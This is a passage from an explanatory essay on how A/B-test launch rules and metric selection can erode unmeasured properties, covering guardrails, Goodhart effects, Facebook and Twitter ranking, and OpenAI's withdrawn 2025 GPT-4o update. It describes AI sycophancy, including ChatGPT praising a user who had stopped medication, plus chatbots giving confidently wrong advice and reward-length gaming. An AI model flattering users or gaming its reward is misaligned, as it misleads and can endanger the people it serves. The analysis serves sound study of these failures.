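Suppose true effects typically vary by 0.5 percentage points, so V is 0.25. If the test's standard error is also 0.5 points, s² is 0.25 too, and the formula halves a measured gain of 1.2% to 0.6%. With four times as many users, s² falls to 0.0625 and the corrected gain is 0.96%.

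The standard formula would also cut a measured gain of 5% to 2.5%, even though that gain is ten standard errors from zero and almost certainly not luck. Mudd and colleagues therefore replace V with (measured effect² + V)/4, which grows with the measured effect. The 1.2% gain then becomes 0.75%, and the 5% gain becomes 4.8%.

They checked the method on 167 experiments that Meta had run twice. Compared with the raw results, the standard formula brought estimates from the first run 12% closer, on average, to the results of the second, and the new formula 21% closer. Neither formula helps when a huge gain is real but comes from a fault, like the Bing bug that raised revenue by 30%.

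The size of the winner's curse depends on what the company wants to know. *Valuing Winners* (2026) compares several definitions of it. Suppose two challengers would truly raise sales by 1% and 2%, but by chance the weaker one shows a 2.5% gain in the test and wins. Its measured gain is 1.5 percentage points above its true effect, which matters for a sales forecast, but only 0.5 points above the best gain available.

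Guardrails are also subject to a winner's curse, because a team whose change fails can alter it slightly and try again. If the change harms a metric by the full margin, each test has a 5% chance of passing it, and the chance of at least one pass in ten independent attempts is 40%. Alcain and colleagues call this the "safe" winner's curse and warn that it can degrade a platform's metrics over time.

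### How Netflix compares launch rules

A company can test written launch rules on its past experiments. Chou and colleagues reviewed 123 Netflix tests and asked how much they would have added to the company's main long-term metric if a given rule had decided every one.

Applying a launch rule to old tests and adding up the winners' measured effects gives a total that is too high, because of the winner's curse. This method can also favour the wrong rule. Keen viewers click more and are more likely to stay subscribed, so if one arm happens to get more of them, both its clicks and its retention will be higher. A rule that picks winners by clicks will then appear to improve retention, even if the new version did nothing. Adding more experiments does not help, because each one has the same kind of error.

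Chou and colleagues avoid this by choosing and measuring with different people:

1. Split the users in each old test at random into, say, ten parts.
2. Apply the rule to nine parts to choose a winner.
3. Measure that winner's effect in the part left out.
4. Repeat until each part has been the one left out, then average the results.

A version can still win because it happened to get a favorable group of users, but that group can't also inflate the measured benefit. The method slightly underestimates a rule's value because the rule uses only nine-tenths of the data.

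Netflix's old rule was to launch the version with the largest significant gain on an existing proxy metric. One alternative applied the same rule to a new proxy. A second was to launch the version with the largest gain on the new proxy, provided that either proxy showed a significant gain. The two alternatives performed about equally when compared on split data, although the obvious method of comparison put the second far ahead.

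Netflix adopted the last rule, which had an estimated 33% higher gain. The p-values were between 0.07 and 0.09, above the usual 0.05 threshold, but the change was easy to make and the possible gain was large. The estimate also assumes that the tests don't affect each other.

A company that judged its guardrails this way could easily undervalue them. Dropping a guardrail on customer complaints would allow more launches, and the rule's score would rise unless the complaints also reduced the long-term metric. The method is good for choosing between ways of pursuing one goal, but the company still has to decide what else to protect.

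### Small losses that pass every test

The grocer's test on 400,000 customers passes both kinds of guardrail, although the true loss could well be 0.4%. Twenty launches that each lose 0.4% would leave the metric at 0.996²⁰, or 92.3%, of its original level. That is a total loss of 7.7%, even though no single launch exceeded the 1% margin.

Each test compares the challenger with the current champion, which already includes any losses from earlier launches. Spotify's *What are Longitudinal Guardrails?* gives the example of fifty launches in a year that each slow an app by 5 milliseconds, for a total of 250 milliseconds.

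Medical statisticians call a similar problem biocreep. Regulators can approve a new drug if a trial shows that it is not much worse than the standard treatment. If that drug then becomes the standard, the next one need only be not much worse than it. After several rounds, doctors could be prescribing something no better than a placebo.

Small guardrail losses are most likely to build up over successive launches when improving the success metric tends to worsen the guardrail, as with advertising revenue and page speed. If launches are as likely to raise a guardrail as to lower it, most of the changes cancel out.

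Smaller margins are rarely practical. To keep the total loss from twenty launches to about 1%, the grocer would need a margin of 0.05% per launch, and a margin 20 times smaller requires 400 times as many users.

It is better to compare new versions with a fixed reference as well as with the current champion. Suppose the grocer keeps its original checkout running for some customers and allows a total loss of 2% against it. After five launches that each lose 0.4%, the total is 1.98%. A sixth like them would take it to 2.38%, so the grocer would have to stop or recover some of the loss first. Medical researchers can do the same by continuing to test new drugs against the original treatment, or against a placebo where that is ethical. Web companies can use holdout groups as the reference, although these become less useful as the old version goes out of date.

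Spotify suggests adding up the estimated effects of all the launches in a period. If 40 launches each appear to slow the app by 2 milliseconds, with a standard error of 3, none of the individual results is significant. But the total is 80 milliseconds with a standard error of 3 × √40, or about 19, so the launches almost certainly slowed the app overall. The true total may be even larger, because changes were more likely to launch if chance made their measured slowdown smaller.

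Spotify also recommends tracking the metric itself from month to month. This takes little effort and can reveal damage from changes that nobody tested, but it can't separate the effect of launches from other causes, such as new users with slower phones.

The problem grows with the number of launches. *AutoLR* (2026) points out that when an automated system accepts a change because of noise, it also alters the baseline for later experiments.

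### Harm hidden in the average

A guardrail usually applies to the average user. If a new version raises use by 1% among 95% of customers but lowers it by 10% among the other 5%, the average still goes up by 0.45%. The harmed group might be people in one country or people whose browser doesn't display the new page properly. Dmitriev and colleagues report that Microsoft sees such differences quite often.

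Bing tested a new way to select ads, and the team had promised to keep the number of ads roughly the same. Revenue rose by 2.3%, and the number of ads per page fell by 0.6%. But the fall came entirely from pages that people saw when they pressed the back button. On the first page of results after a search, which mattered more, the number of ads rose by 0.3%, so the team concluded that the test had missed its goal.

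The usual remedy is a separate guardrail for each important group. However, a group with 5% of the users needs a test with 20 times the traffic to get a result as precise as the one for all users. Checking many groups also produces false alarms. Microsoft's software searches for differences between groups automatically, since there are too many combinations to check by hand.

The way analysts group users can also create errors. In another Bing test, analysts separated people who saw extra links below a search result from people who did not. Visits per user rose in both groups but did not change overall. The new version had shown the extra links to fewer people, and those who no longer saw them were less active than the rest of the first group but more active than the second. Moving them to the second group raised both averages without changing anyone's behaviour. Analysts can avoid this by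 grouping people by something the new version can't affect, such as the country where they lived before the test.

### When users affect one another

The version one person gets can affect other people on social networks or anywhere people share a limited supply, such as the drivers in a city.

Suppose two districts each have 100 taxi trips an hour. A ride-hailing company offers drivers a bonus in the first district, and some drivers move there from the second. The first district now has 110 trips an hour and the second has 90. An A/B test that compares them shows a gain of 22%, although the total is still 200 trips. The comparison district's loss makes the bonus look better, so a guardrail that compares the two districts would not catch the harm.

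One solution is to assign whole cities or groups of neighbouring districts to the same version, so that fewer people cross from one arm to the other. Another is a switchback test, which alternates the whole market between versions, for example every half hour. Both reduce the problem but also reduce statistical power. A test that assigns whole cities has only 50 units if it covers a million riders in 50 cities. A switchback test can also give biased results if drivers who came for a bonus are still there after the bonus ends.

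Kim, Byun and Jang (2026), in *Bias-Aware Guardrail Selection Under Network Interference*, tried to make a guardrail work despite such effects. They built a simulation with 232 zones from 3.1 million ride-hailing trips in New York. In it, a company could pay drivers bonuses in some zones but had to protect the 46 where riders waited longest. The waits and trip numbers were real, but the researchers chose the effects of the bonuses, so they knew which bonus plans were harmful.

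In the harder version of the simulation, a plan could increase total trips while hurting the protected zones. A simple rule chose the plan with the highest estimated gain among those whose estimated harm was within the limit. With six months of simulated data, 16% of its choices exceeded the limit. Kim and colleagues' method also allows for sampling error and for bias from sparse data, and keeps the old arrangement if no plan is clearly safe. Only 2 of its 3,571 choices, or 0.06%, exceeded the limit. But it kept the old arrangement about a quarter of the time, and its average gain was 43% lower than the simple rule's.

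The protection depends on knowing which zones a bonus affects. The method assumed that a bonus affected only neighbouring zones. When the effects were instead made to follow the routes people actually travelled, 1,286 of the method's 2,300 choices broke the limit.

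## What selection does to properties no metric covers, 2018 to 2026

Guardrails protect only what someone has thought to measure. When a company promotes a challenger, it also gets any behaviour that the metrics in the launch rule don't cover.

Suppose an online shop tests versions of its customer service chatbot and deploys whichever passes the fewest chats to human staff. One version happens to sound more certain than the others when the refund rules are unclear. Customers who get a confident answer rarely ask for a person, so this version wins the test, and more customers now get wrong advice about refunds. The versions already differed in accuracy, and the shop's metric favoured a less accurate one, although nobody intended this or trained the chatbot to give wrong answers.

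Animal breeders know the problem well. Farmers who chose dairy cows mainly for their milk ended up with less fertile cows.

### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways that choosing by a metric can break the metric's link to the goal. For the shop, the metric is the share of chats that finish without staff, and the goal is to solve customers' problems.

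Regressional Goodhart comes from the ordinary gap between a metric and the goal it stands for. In the simplest model, the metric equals the goal plus noise, where noise is anything that moves the metric without helping anyone, such as customers who give up and leave. The version with the highest score probably solves more problems than average, but it probably also has more noise than average. If the goal and the noise vary equally, a version 2 points above average on the metric is typically only 1 point above average at solving problems, so the shop gains less than it thinks. The winner's curse is the case where the noise is luck in the test, but other noise remains even when the shop has enough traffic to measure the metric perfectly. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on how agents can reason about a world they are part of, compares regressional Goodhart to picking basketball players by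 height alone, and calls it the easiest kind of Goodhart to deal with because statisticians can correct for it.

The link can also break outside the range in which anyone has observed it, which is called extremal Goodhart. Suppose the shop's old versions gave replies of 100 to 200 words, and the shorter replies solved more problems and led to fewer transfers. The shop keeps promoting versions with shorter replies until the replies are 20 words long and leave out steps the customer needs. The metric may still look good if confused customers leave instead of asking for staff. Either the shop fitted too simple a rule to its old data, or very short replies work differently from longer ones. Such a sharp change is hard to predict because the earlier tests show no sign of it.

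Causal Goodhart happens when someone changes the metric in a way that does not advance the goal. A challenger that hides the button for reaching a person would reduce transfers without solving any more problems. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of language models optimised against an automatic scorer, gives a less obvious example. Long answers may tend to be better because informative answers are longer. A developer who selects for length then gets longer answers that are no more informative.

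Adversarial Goodhart involves other people with their own goals. If the shop pays an outside supplier for every model it promotes, the supplier could program its challenger to mark a chat as solved whenever the customer pauses. Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate such incentives with a story from colonial India, possibly untrue, in which the British authorities paid for dead cobras and people started breeding the snakes.

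Manheim and Garrabrant point out that regressional and extremal Goodhart can arise from selection alone. A company can therefore suffer from both just by choosing among the model versions it already has.

### What ten promotions cost

How fast repeated promotion can reduce an unmeasured property can be roughly estimated with a simple model. In each round, a company tests 20 new candidates and promotes the one with the best score on a metric, M. Nobody measures another property, H, such as the accuracy of refund advice. M and H are normally distributed across the candidates, with correlation r. If r is −0.2, a candidate one standard deviation above average on M is typically 0.2 standard deviations below average on H.

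The best of 20 draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The expected change in H per round, in standard deviations, is therefore

expected change in H = 1.87 × r.

If each promotion adds its effect to the ones before, the changes build up as follows:

| Correlation r | Expected change in H, one round | Expected change, ten rounds | Chance that H is lower after ten rounds |
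|---|---|---|---|
| +0.2 | +0.37 | +3.7 | 12% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| −0.2 | −0.37 | −3.7 | 88% |
| −0.5 | −0.93 | −9.3 | over 99% |

When r is zero, H still changes, because each winner brings a random value of H. After ten rounds this drift is typically √10, or about 3.2 standard deviations, in either direction. A company where r is zero has about a 12% chance of losing 3.7 standard deviations or more in that time, so a fall of that size at one company does not prove that selection caused it. But drift grows with the square root of the number of rounds, while the expected loss from selection grows in proportion to the number of rounds. After 40 rounds, the typical drift is 6.3 and the expected loss at r = −0.2 is 14.9.

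Suppose the shop's chatbot initially gives correct refund advice 95% of the time, and accuracy varies between candidates with a standard deviation of half a percentage point. Ten rounds at r = −0.2 would lower its accuracy to about 93.1%. Wrong answers would rise from 5% to 6.9%, an increase of more than a third.

Each round's loss is only about 0.19 points, which is very hard to detect. By the sample-size formula in the first section, the shop would need to check about 218,000 refund answers for each model to detect it reliably. The shop could instead measure both M and H for every candidate and look for the correlation, but detecting a correlation of −0.2 with 80% power takes about 194 candidates. At 20 a round, it would have enough data only at the end of the tenth round, after the losses had already occurred.

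How often a company promotes a new model matters more than how many candidates it tests in each round. The best of 1,000 candidates averages 3.24 standard deviations above the mean on M, so at r = −0.2 a single round lowers the unmeasured property by 0.65 standard deviations. Splitting the same 1,000 candidates into fifty rounds of 20 lowers it by 18.7. It also raises M far more, which is the reason for promoting often.

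### Where the model breaks down

The calculation assumes new candidates in every round. If the company kept re-entering the 19 losers, the loss would shrink each time, because the next winner would be the runner-up, which averages 1.41 standard deviations above the mean, and the one after that would average 1.13.

The calculation also assumes that M contains no noise. In a real test, luck helps decide the winner, which weakens the selection. If chance differences between the groups vary as much as the true effects do, the loss in H over ten rounds falls from 3.7 to 2.6. The true gain in M falls by the same proportion, so the company still loses as much H for each unit of gain in M, and better experiments speed up both the gain and the loss.

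H can keep falling after a product has stopped improving, because the formula depends on how much H varies between candidates, not on how much M does. After years of tuning, the best candidate may raise M by only a tenth of a percent, but if the candidates still differ in accuracy as much as they used to, picking the one with the highest M lowers accuracy by as much as before. This holds only while the test is precise enough to identify that candidate.

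Another assumption is that candidates have the same H as the champion on average, but many properties are easier to break than to improve. If a typical change lowers H by 0.1 standard deviations, ten rounds lower it by 1 standard deviation even when r is zero.

The effects may not keep adding up either. If the chatbot gets bad enough, customers will come back angry and ask for staff, transfers will rise, and accurate versions will start to score better on the metric. Selection on a business metric therefore tends to correct harms that customers notice quickly and can trace to the product, but it offers little protection against harms they never notice or harms to people who are not customers.

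The normal curve is probably the least realistic assumption. Suppose M and H are unrelated among ordinary candidates, but one candidate in 100 has a fault that raises M by 5 standard deviations and lowers H by 5. The correlation across all candidates is again about −0.2. But a round of 20 candidates has an 18% chance of including a faulty one, which will almost certainly win. The Bing ranking bug would have won this way if Bing had chosen by revenue. The expected loss in H over ten rounds is about 8 standard deviations instead of 3.7.

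El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove a general result about such extreme cases. Pushing a measure too far can be merely useless, which they call the weak form of Goodhart's law, or harmful, which they call the strong form. Which form applies depends on the tails of the distribution of the discrepancy between the measure and the true goal. Harm is more likely when the tails are long, meaning that huge discrepancies are not very rare. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) extends the analysis to cases where the goal and the discrepancy are related, as they often are in a product.

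Measuring H can be surprisingly cheap in terms of M. Suppose the company could measure both accurately and chose winners by

score = M + 0.2 × H,

with both in standard deviations. At r = −0.2, the expected change in H would then be zero, and the company would still get 98% of its former gain in M. With ten such properties, unrelated to one another, protecting them all would leave 77%. A strong conflict is much more expensive. At r = −0.8, keeping H steady costs 40% of the gain.

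### Leaving attributes out of the goal

Improving a metric often worsens an unmeasured property because both depend on something scarce, such as screen space or a user's attention. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this situation with a designer who cares about several attributes of the world but gives an AI system a goal that includes only some of them.

In their example, a designer cares equally about four attributes of a feed: ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. The designer's total is the sum of the four scores. A limit on resources says that the squares of the scores can add up to at most 100. Revenue and engagement are easier to measure, so only they go into the goal. If the feed starts with scores of 1, 1, 7 and 7, it could develop like this:

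| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Goal given to the system | Designer's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Limit | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The first half of the optimisation increases the total benefit. After that, performance on the goal keeps improving while the total benefit falls. A company that checked its goal against expert opinion early on would have found that the two agreed.

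As long as an attribute missing from the goal is above its minimum, the system can lower it, use the freed resources on something in the goal, and get a better score. So if the system settles anywhere, it settles where every missing attribute is at its minimum.

That need not be a disaster, since the minimum might be acceptable. The main theorem gives the conditions under which it is one, whichever attributes the designer puts in the goal and whatever method the system uses:

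- The designer's utility and the use of resources both rise continuously with every attribute.
- For any level of utility, the states that are possible and reach at least that level form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, going too far in any direction leads to something either impossible or undesirable.
- At least one missing attribute can fall far enough.
- The system pushes its goal as high as it can go.

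Then, for any level of utility the designer names, however low, the system ends up at or below that level if the missing attribute's minimum is low enough. The second condition is also necessary, because without it a system could maximise some incomplete goal without this result.

Diminishing returns are enough to meet the second condition, given a few technical assumptions. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility the designer gains for each extra unit of resources spent on it. In the feed, revenue has a sensitivity of 0.5 when its score is 1 and 0.07 when its score is 7. The loss in this example stops at 14.1 because a score below zero would use up resources too. If lowering well-being always freed more resources, the total could keep falling.

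Companies don't optimise indefinitely, since they can choose only among their engineers' ideas and their users can leave. A better model can also raise all four scores at once, which in effect loosens the resource limit. The theorem is therefore probably a better guide to mature products, where the easy improvements are gone, than to new ones. It does explain how a metric with a good record can turn bad, because the correlation between revenue and the designer's total changes sign at the midpoint.

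Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer three remedies. One is to make the system leave every attribute missing from the goal unchanged, so that any gain in the goal is a real gain. But with diversity and well-being fixed at 7, the feed has no spare resources, so revenue and engagement stay at 1 and the total stays at 16 instead of rising to 20. It is also hard to keep a system from affecting many things that nobody has listed.

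Another remedy is to revise the goal regularly so that it always contains the attributes with the highest sensitivity. The designer would let the system raise revenue and engagement until all four scores reached 5, and then stop it. This guarantees improvement if the system wastes nothing and the designer reviews the goal often relative to how fast the system changes the world. If the system might waste resources, for instance by destroying diversity for almost no revenue, only switching it off at once guarantees that nothing is lost.

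Combining the two works best. At each step, the designer puts only the most and least sensitive attributes in the goal and freezes the others. In the feed, the system could trade diversity for revenue until both were 5, then well-being for engagement until both were 5, which would give the best possible total of 20.

Kohavi and Thomke's advice to review the evaluation criterion every year is a mild form of the second remedy, although a year is a long time at a company that launches hundreds of changes. A review also works only if someone can observe the attributes the criterion omits. In the model, the designer observes the whole state of the world before revising the goal, but a company may have no reliable measure of its community's well-being.

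### Facebook counts comments

In January 2018 Facebook tried to replace a poor goal with a better one. *Bringing People Closer Together* (Mosseri, 2018), by the head of News Feed, announced that the company would favour posts from friends and family and posts that start conversations. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result. The company had already accepted a similar loss. WBGO (2018), an American radio station, reported that early changes, including one to video recommendations in late 2017, had cut use by about 5%, or 50 million hours a day.

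Documents later leaked from the company showed a further motive. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021, Wall Street Journal) reported that comments, likes and reshares had been falling through 2017, and that staff feared people might eventually stop using Facebook.

The company measured its success in "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment, message or reshare earned 30, with multipliers that depended on how the people knew each other. Before multipliers, a post with 20 likes and 15 long, angry comments would score 20 + (15 × 30) = 470, compared with 300 for a post with 300 likes.

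A Facebook staff member asked whether counting reactions five times as much as likes would fill the feed with more controversial posts than agreeable ones, according to Nieman Lab (2021).

The change was a success by Facebook's own measures. In tests in August 2018, time spent fell, as expected, but comments declined more slowly and the number of daily users mostly improved. Users also found posts from close friends more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances. But when Facebook's data scientists surveyed users that summer, many felt their feeds had got worse.

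Publishers and politicians had begun to adapt. BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook that its most divisive posts were going viral while its videos and self-care articles struggled. He had a commercial interest in complaining, since BuzzFeed's traffic had dropped 13% in the first half of the year. In Poland, one party's social media team told Facebook researchers that the new ranking had led it to shift from an even mix of positive and negative posts to 80% negative. The figure is the party's own estimate, but the researchers heard similar complaints from Spain, Taiwan and India.

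Hagey and Horwitz also cite an outside analysis in which insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43% over 15 months. This is weaker evidence against the ranking because the period began before the change, with the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017, and those clashes would have made people angrier anyway.

The Polish case is an example of adversarial Goodhart, which A/B tests are bad at detecting. If Facebook tries a new ranking on 1% of users, a party gains almost nothing by rewriting its posts for them. Once everyone has the new ranking, the party makes its posts angrier. A holdout group on the old ranking would see those posts too, so even a long comparison between the two groups would miss part of the harm.

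Facebook's staff proposed several repairs. One was to reduce a boost for posts that people were likely to share or comment on as the posts passed down a chain of reshares. Early tests showed that reducing the boost for civic and health information also reduced false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. Staff then proposed extending it to other subjects. According to a memo by Anna Stepanov, who led the team, Zuckerberg was open to testing this, but a launch would depend on the effect on MSI, the metric that had caused the problem: "We wouldn’t launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

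Other fixes failed for technical reasons. Facebook could halve the score of a post it considered bad, which pushed most such posts far down the feed. But Nieman Lab reports that a few posts had scores as high as a billion, and halving those presumably still left the posts prominent in the feed.

Facebook disputed this account of its motives. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will exploit any optimisation and that the company had a team to find and limit the damage. A spokesman, Andy Stone, pointed out that partisan divisions in America had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. Clegg (2021), the company's head of global affairs, wrote in *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong* that the reporters had cherry-picked quotations and that some proposed fixes would do more harm than good. Clegg has a point about selection, because outsiders have seen only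 the documents that somebody chose to leak. He did not dispute the point system or the August 2018 results.

An experiment from February 2018 also complicates the case against ranking. Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* (2021) reports that a Facebook researcher turned off almost all News Feed ranking for 0.05% of users. Engagement dropped sharply and people hid 50% more posts, which suggests that ranking had been sparing them things they disliked. Facebook also made more money from these users, so by ranking the feed it was giving up some immediate revenue to keep people engaged.

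### A repair that cost sessions

In 2020 Facebook tried to measure the missing property directly by asking users whether particular posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". Users were more likely to rate the posts that reached the most people as "bad for the world". *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020), a New York Times report based on internal documents and interviews, describes what happened next.

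Facebook engineers trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad for the world, and moved those posts down the feed. In the first test, people saw less objectionable content but opened Facebook less often, which lowered sessions, a metric executives watched closely. An internal summary called the results good apart from the fall in sessions, "which motivated us to try a different approach."

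In a second test, the team demoted a larger set of posts, but less strongly. Users saw more objectionable posts than in the first test, while sessions and time spent did not fall. Facebook approved this version.

The team had measured both the harm and the fall in sessions, and it still used sessions to decide how much of the harm to remove. Roose and colleagues do not give the size of the fall, so nobody outside can judge whether the trade was reasonable. A spokesman, Joe Osborne, said that Facebook never changes News Feed solely because of the effect on time spent. That is compatible with the reported events, since the team was looking at sessions and weighed them against the harm. Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of the platform's integrity, denied that the company had shelved two other tools because of politics or because people would use the platform less. The tools were a fact-checking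 notice and a filter for posts that attract hateful comments. Rosen said the notice had worked less well than hoped and the filter could have punished publishers unfairly.

Bing used session counts to protect its users from bad search results. On a social feed, people may come back often because a post has made them angry or worried, so more sessions can be a sign of a worse product.

Still, the fall in sessions might mean that people found the cleaner feed less interesting, and a company needs a good reason to override its users' choices. Joel Kaplan, Facebook's policy chief, reportedly made a similar argument when he called earlier efforts to make conversations more civil "paternalistic". The Wall Street Journal (2020) reported that senior executives had largely shelved the company's research on divisiveness and had weakened or blocked attempts to apply it. The charge of paternalism is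 weaker against the 2020 experiment, because users judged which posts were bad for the world.

### An audit of Twitter's ranking

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, measured the difference between what people click on and what they say they want on Twitter, now called X. Twitter ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it for two minutes. Its own randomised tests had found that people spent more time on the site with this ranking than with a chronological feed, so by that measure the engagement ranking deserved to be the champion.

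The researchers preregistered their hypotheses and recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order, without seeing which list each came from. Because everyone rated both lists, differences between people could not distort the comparison.

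| Outcome, ranked feed compared with latest tweets | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of political opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader's anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
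| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

A difference of 0.47 standard deviations is noticeable, but the two sets of ratings still overlap a lot. If the ratings followed a normal curve, a random tweet from the ranked feed would be angrier than a random tweet from the other list about 63% of the time.

The last two rows are the most relevant to promotion. People wanted the ranked tweets slightly more overall, so the engagement metric had some value. But they wanted the ranked political tweets less than the political tweets they would have seen without the ranking. Twitter could have learned this only by asking them, because its test of time spent favoured the same ranking.

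Milli and colleagues also built a feed from stated preferences, using the ten tweets that each person most wanted to see out of roughly 20. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but almost entirely because it removed tweets by the reader's political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. A company that replaced engagement with stated preferences might therefore reduce exposure to opposing views, a different unmeasured property. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, they greatly reduced hostility without this side effect, which again suggests that it helps to include the missing property in the score.

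The study's participants came from an online site for paid tasks and were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. They rated tweets one by one rather than scrolling through a feed, and the alternative feed could draw on only about 20 tweets. The study compared two finished rankings at one moment and did not trace a series of model promotions. Twitter also trained its models to predict engagement, so selection between versions was not the only influence on the rankings.

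The effect on opinions may not last either. Milli and colleagues cite a large 2023 experiment by Guess and colleagues, who changed the ranking on Facebook and Instagram for some users during an election campaign and found no significant effect on how people felt about their political opponents after up to three months. That result is a serious objection to the claim that engagement ranking polarises users, but it does not settle the question, because people in both groups still saw posts by publishers who had adapted to the usual ranking. A holdout group in Poland would have had the same weakness.

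### Evidence from the courts, 2025 and 2026

Lawsuits over children's use of social media have since revealed more internal documents. The Markup's *We're basically pushers* (2026) describes two sets of cases, one in California's state courts and one in federal court there. Much of what the public knows comes from the plaintiffs, who choose the passages that help them most.

According to a summary by Tech Oversight (2025), a group that campaigns against large technology companies, one filing shows that Instagram's growth team studied whether to make teenagers' accounts private by default. By 2020 the team had concluded that Instagram would lose 1.5 million monthly active teenagers a year if it did. The plaintiffs allege that this was why Instagram's owner, Meta (then called Facebook), did not make the change at the time. Private accounts would have failed a live test judged on active users,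 whatever their effect on teenagers' safety.

RNZ (2025), New Zealand's public broadcaster, reported that the plaintiffs also allege Meta blocked tests of safety features that it feared might hurt growth. If that is true, anyone looking only at Meta's completed experiments would underestimate how strongly it selected for growth, because some challengers were never tested.

In August 2026, Instagram's leading data scientist told a Tennessee jury that the company aims to increase teenagers' sessions, not their time in the app, according to Law360's *Instagram Wants Teen 'Sessions,' Not Time, Tenn. Jury Told*. He admitted that time in the app had also been rising. The distinction may matter less than it sounds, since sessions were the metric that held back the 2020 repair to News Feed.

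Meta argued in its defence that safety and business do not conflict. Law360's *Instagram Algorithm Czar Tells Jury Safety Helps Profits* reports that the executive responsible for Instagram's algorithm testified that protecting children also protects profits. This amounts to claiming that r is positive in the selection model, in which case choosing versions by a business metric would tend to make Instagram safer. Meta could check this by comparing the effects on safety and on the business metric across its past experiments, if it measured both. Documents unsealed in October 2026 cast some doubt on whether it did. They show the company rebuffing its own employees' efforts to study how social media affects teenagers' health, according to Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt*.

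## A chat model wins its A/B test and is withdrawn, 2025 to 2026

In April 2025 OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, the default model in its chatbot, ChatGPT. The new version had done well in an A/B test, but three days after the launch began, OpenAI decided to withdraw it because it flattered people and agreed with them far too readily. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, and none of OpenAI's launch metrics recorded it.

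Users quickly found absurd examples. When one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). Their New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, was based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Other ChatGPT replies could have hurt someone. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes a user who had stopped taking medication and reported hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT praised the user for speaking up.

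### What OpenAI checked before the launch

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week after the launch, describes the company's reviews and how the update did in them.

| Review | What it covered | Result in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat quality, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Spot checks | Experienced staff talked to the model and judged how it behaved | Some testers said it felt slightly off |
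| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Did not block the launch |
| Small A/B test | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns | Users seemed to like it |

The safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mainly covered deliberate misuse. OpenAI also measured deception and hallucination, where a model confidently states falsehoods, but it used those results more to track progress than to stop a release.

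No evaluation in the launch process covered sycophancy, although OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, already included an instruction to avoid it. A basic test is fairly easy to build. An evaluator can ask each factual question twice, adding a user's mistaken opinion the second time, and count how often the answer changes. OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Sycophancy was therefore much easier to measure than the well-being of Facebook's community.

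OpenAI launched the update because of positive signals from users in the A/B test, despite the unease of some testers. A week later, it called the launch the wrong decision.

The decision to launch was more defensible at the time than it looks now. Experts at web companies are usually poor at predicting which changes users will like, and "slightly off" is a vague complaint. But OpenAI's testers were judging the model against the company's own standard of behaviour, which the A/B test did not measure, rather than predicting whether users would like it. OpenAI could also have delayed the launch for a few days to work out what felt off. Under a bank's rules on effective challenge, the testers would have had the authority to insist on that delay.

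### How flattery got into the model

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes replies to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely.

For the April update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. These votes are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to vote for replies that agree with them. The new signal and several other changes had each looked beneficial on their own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

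OpenAI has not published the weights of its signals, but an invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest reply 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users' votes give them 5 and 9. If approval makes up a share w of the total reward, the scores are:

honest reply = 8(1 − w) + 5w = 8 − 3w

flattering reply = 6(1 − w) + 9w = 6 + 3w

The honest reply scores higher as long as w is below one-third. Suppose engineers are considering two changes, each of which would give approval a weight of 20%. They test each one alone, the honest reply wins 7.4 to 6.6 both times, and they approve both. Together the changes raise the weight to 40%, and the flattering reply wins 7.2 to 6.8.

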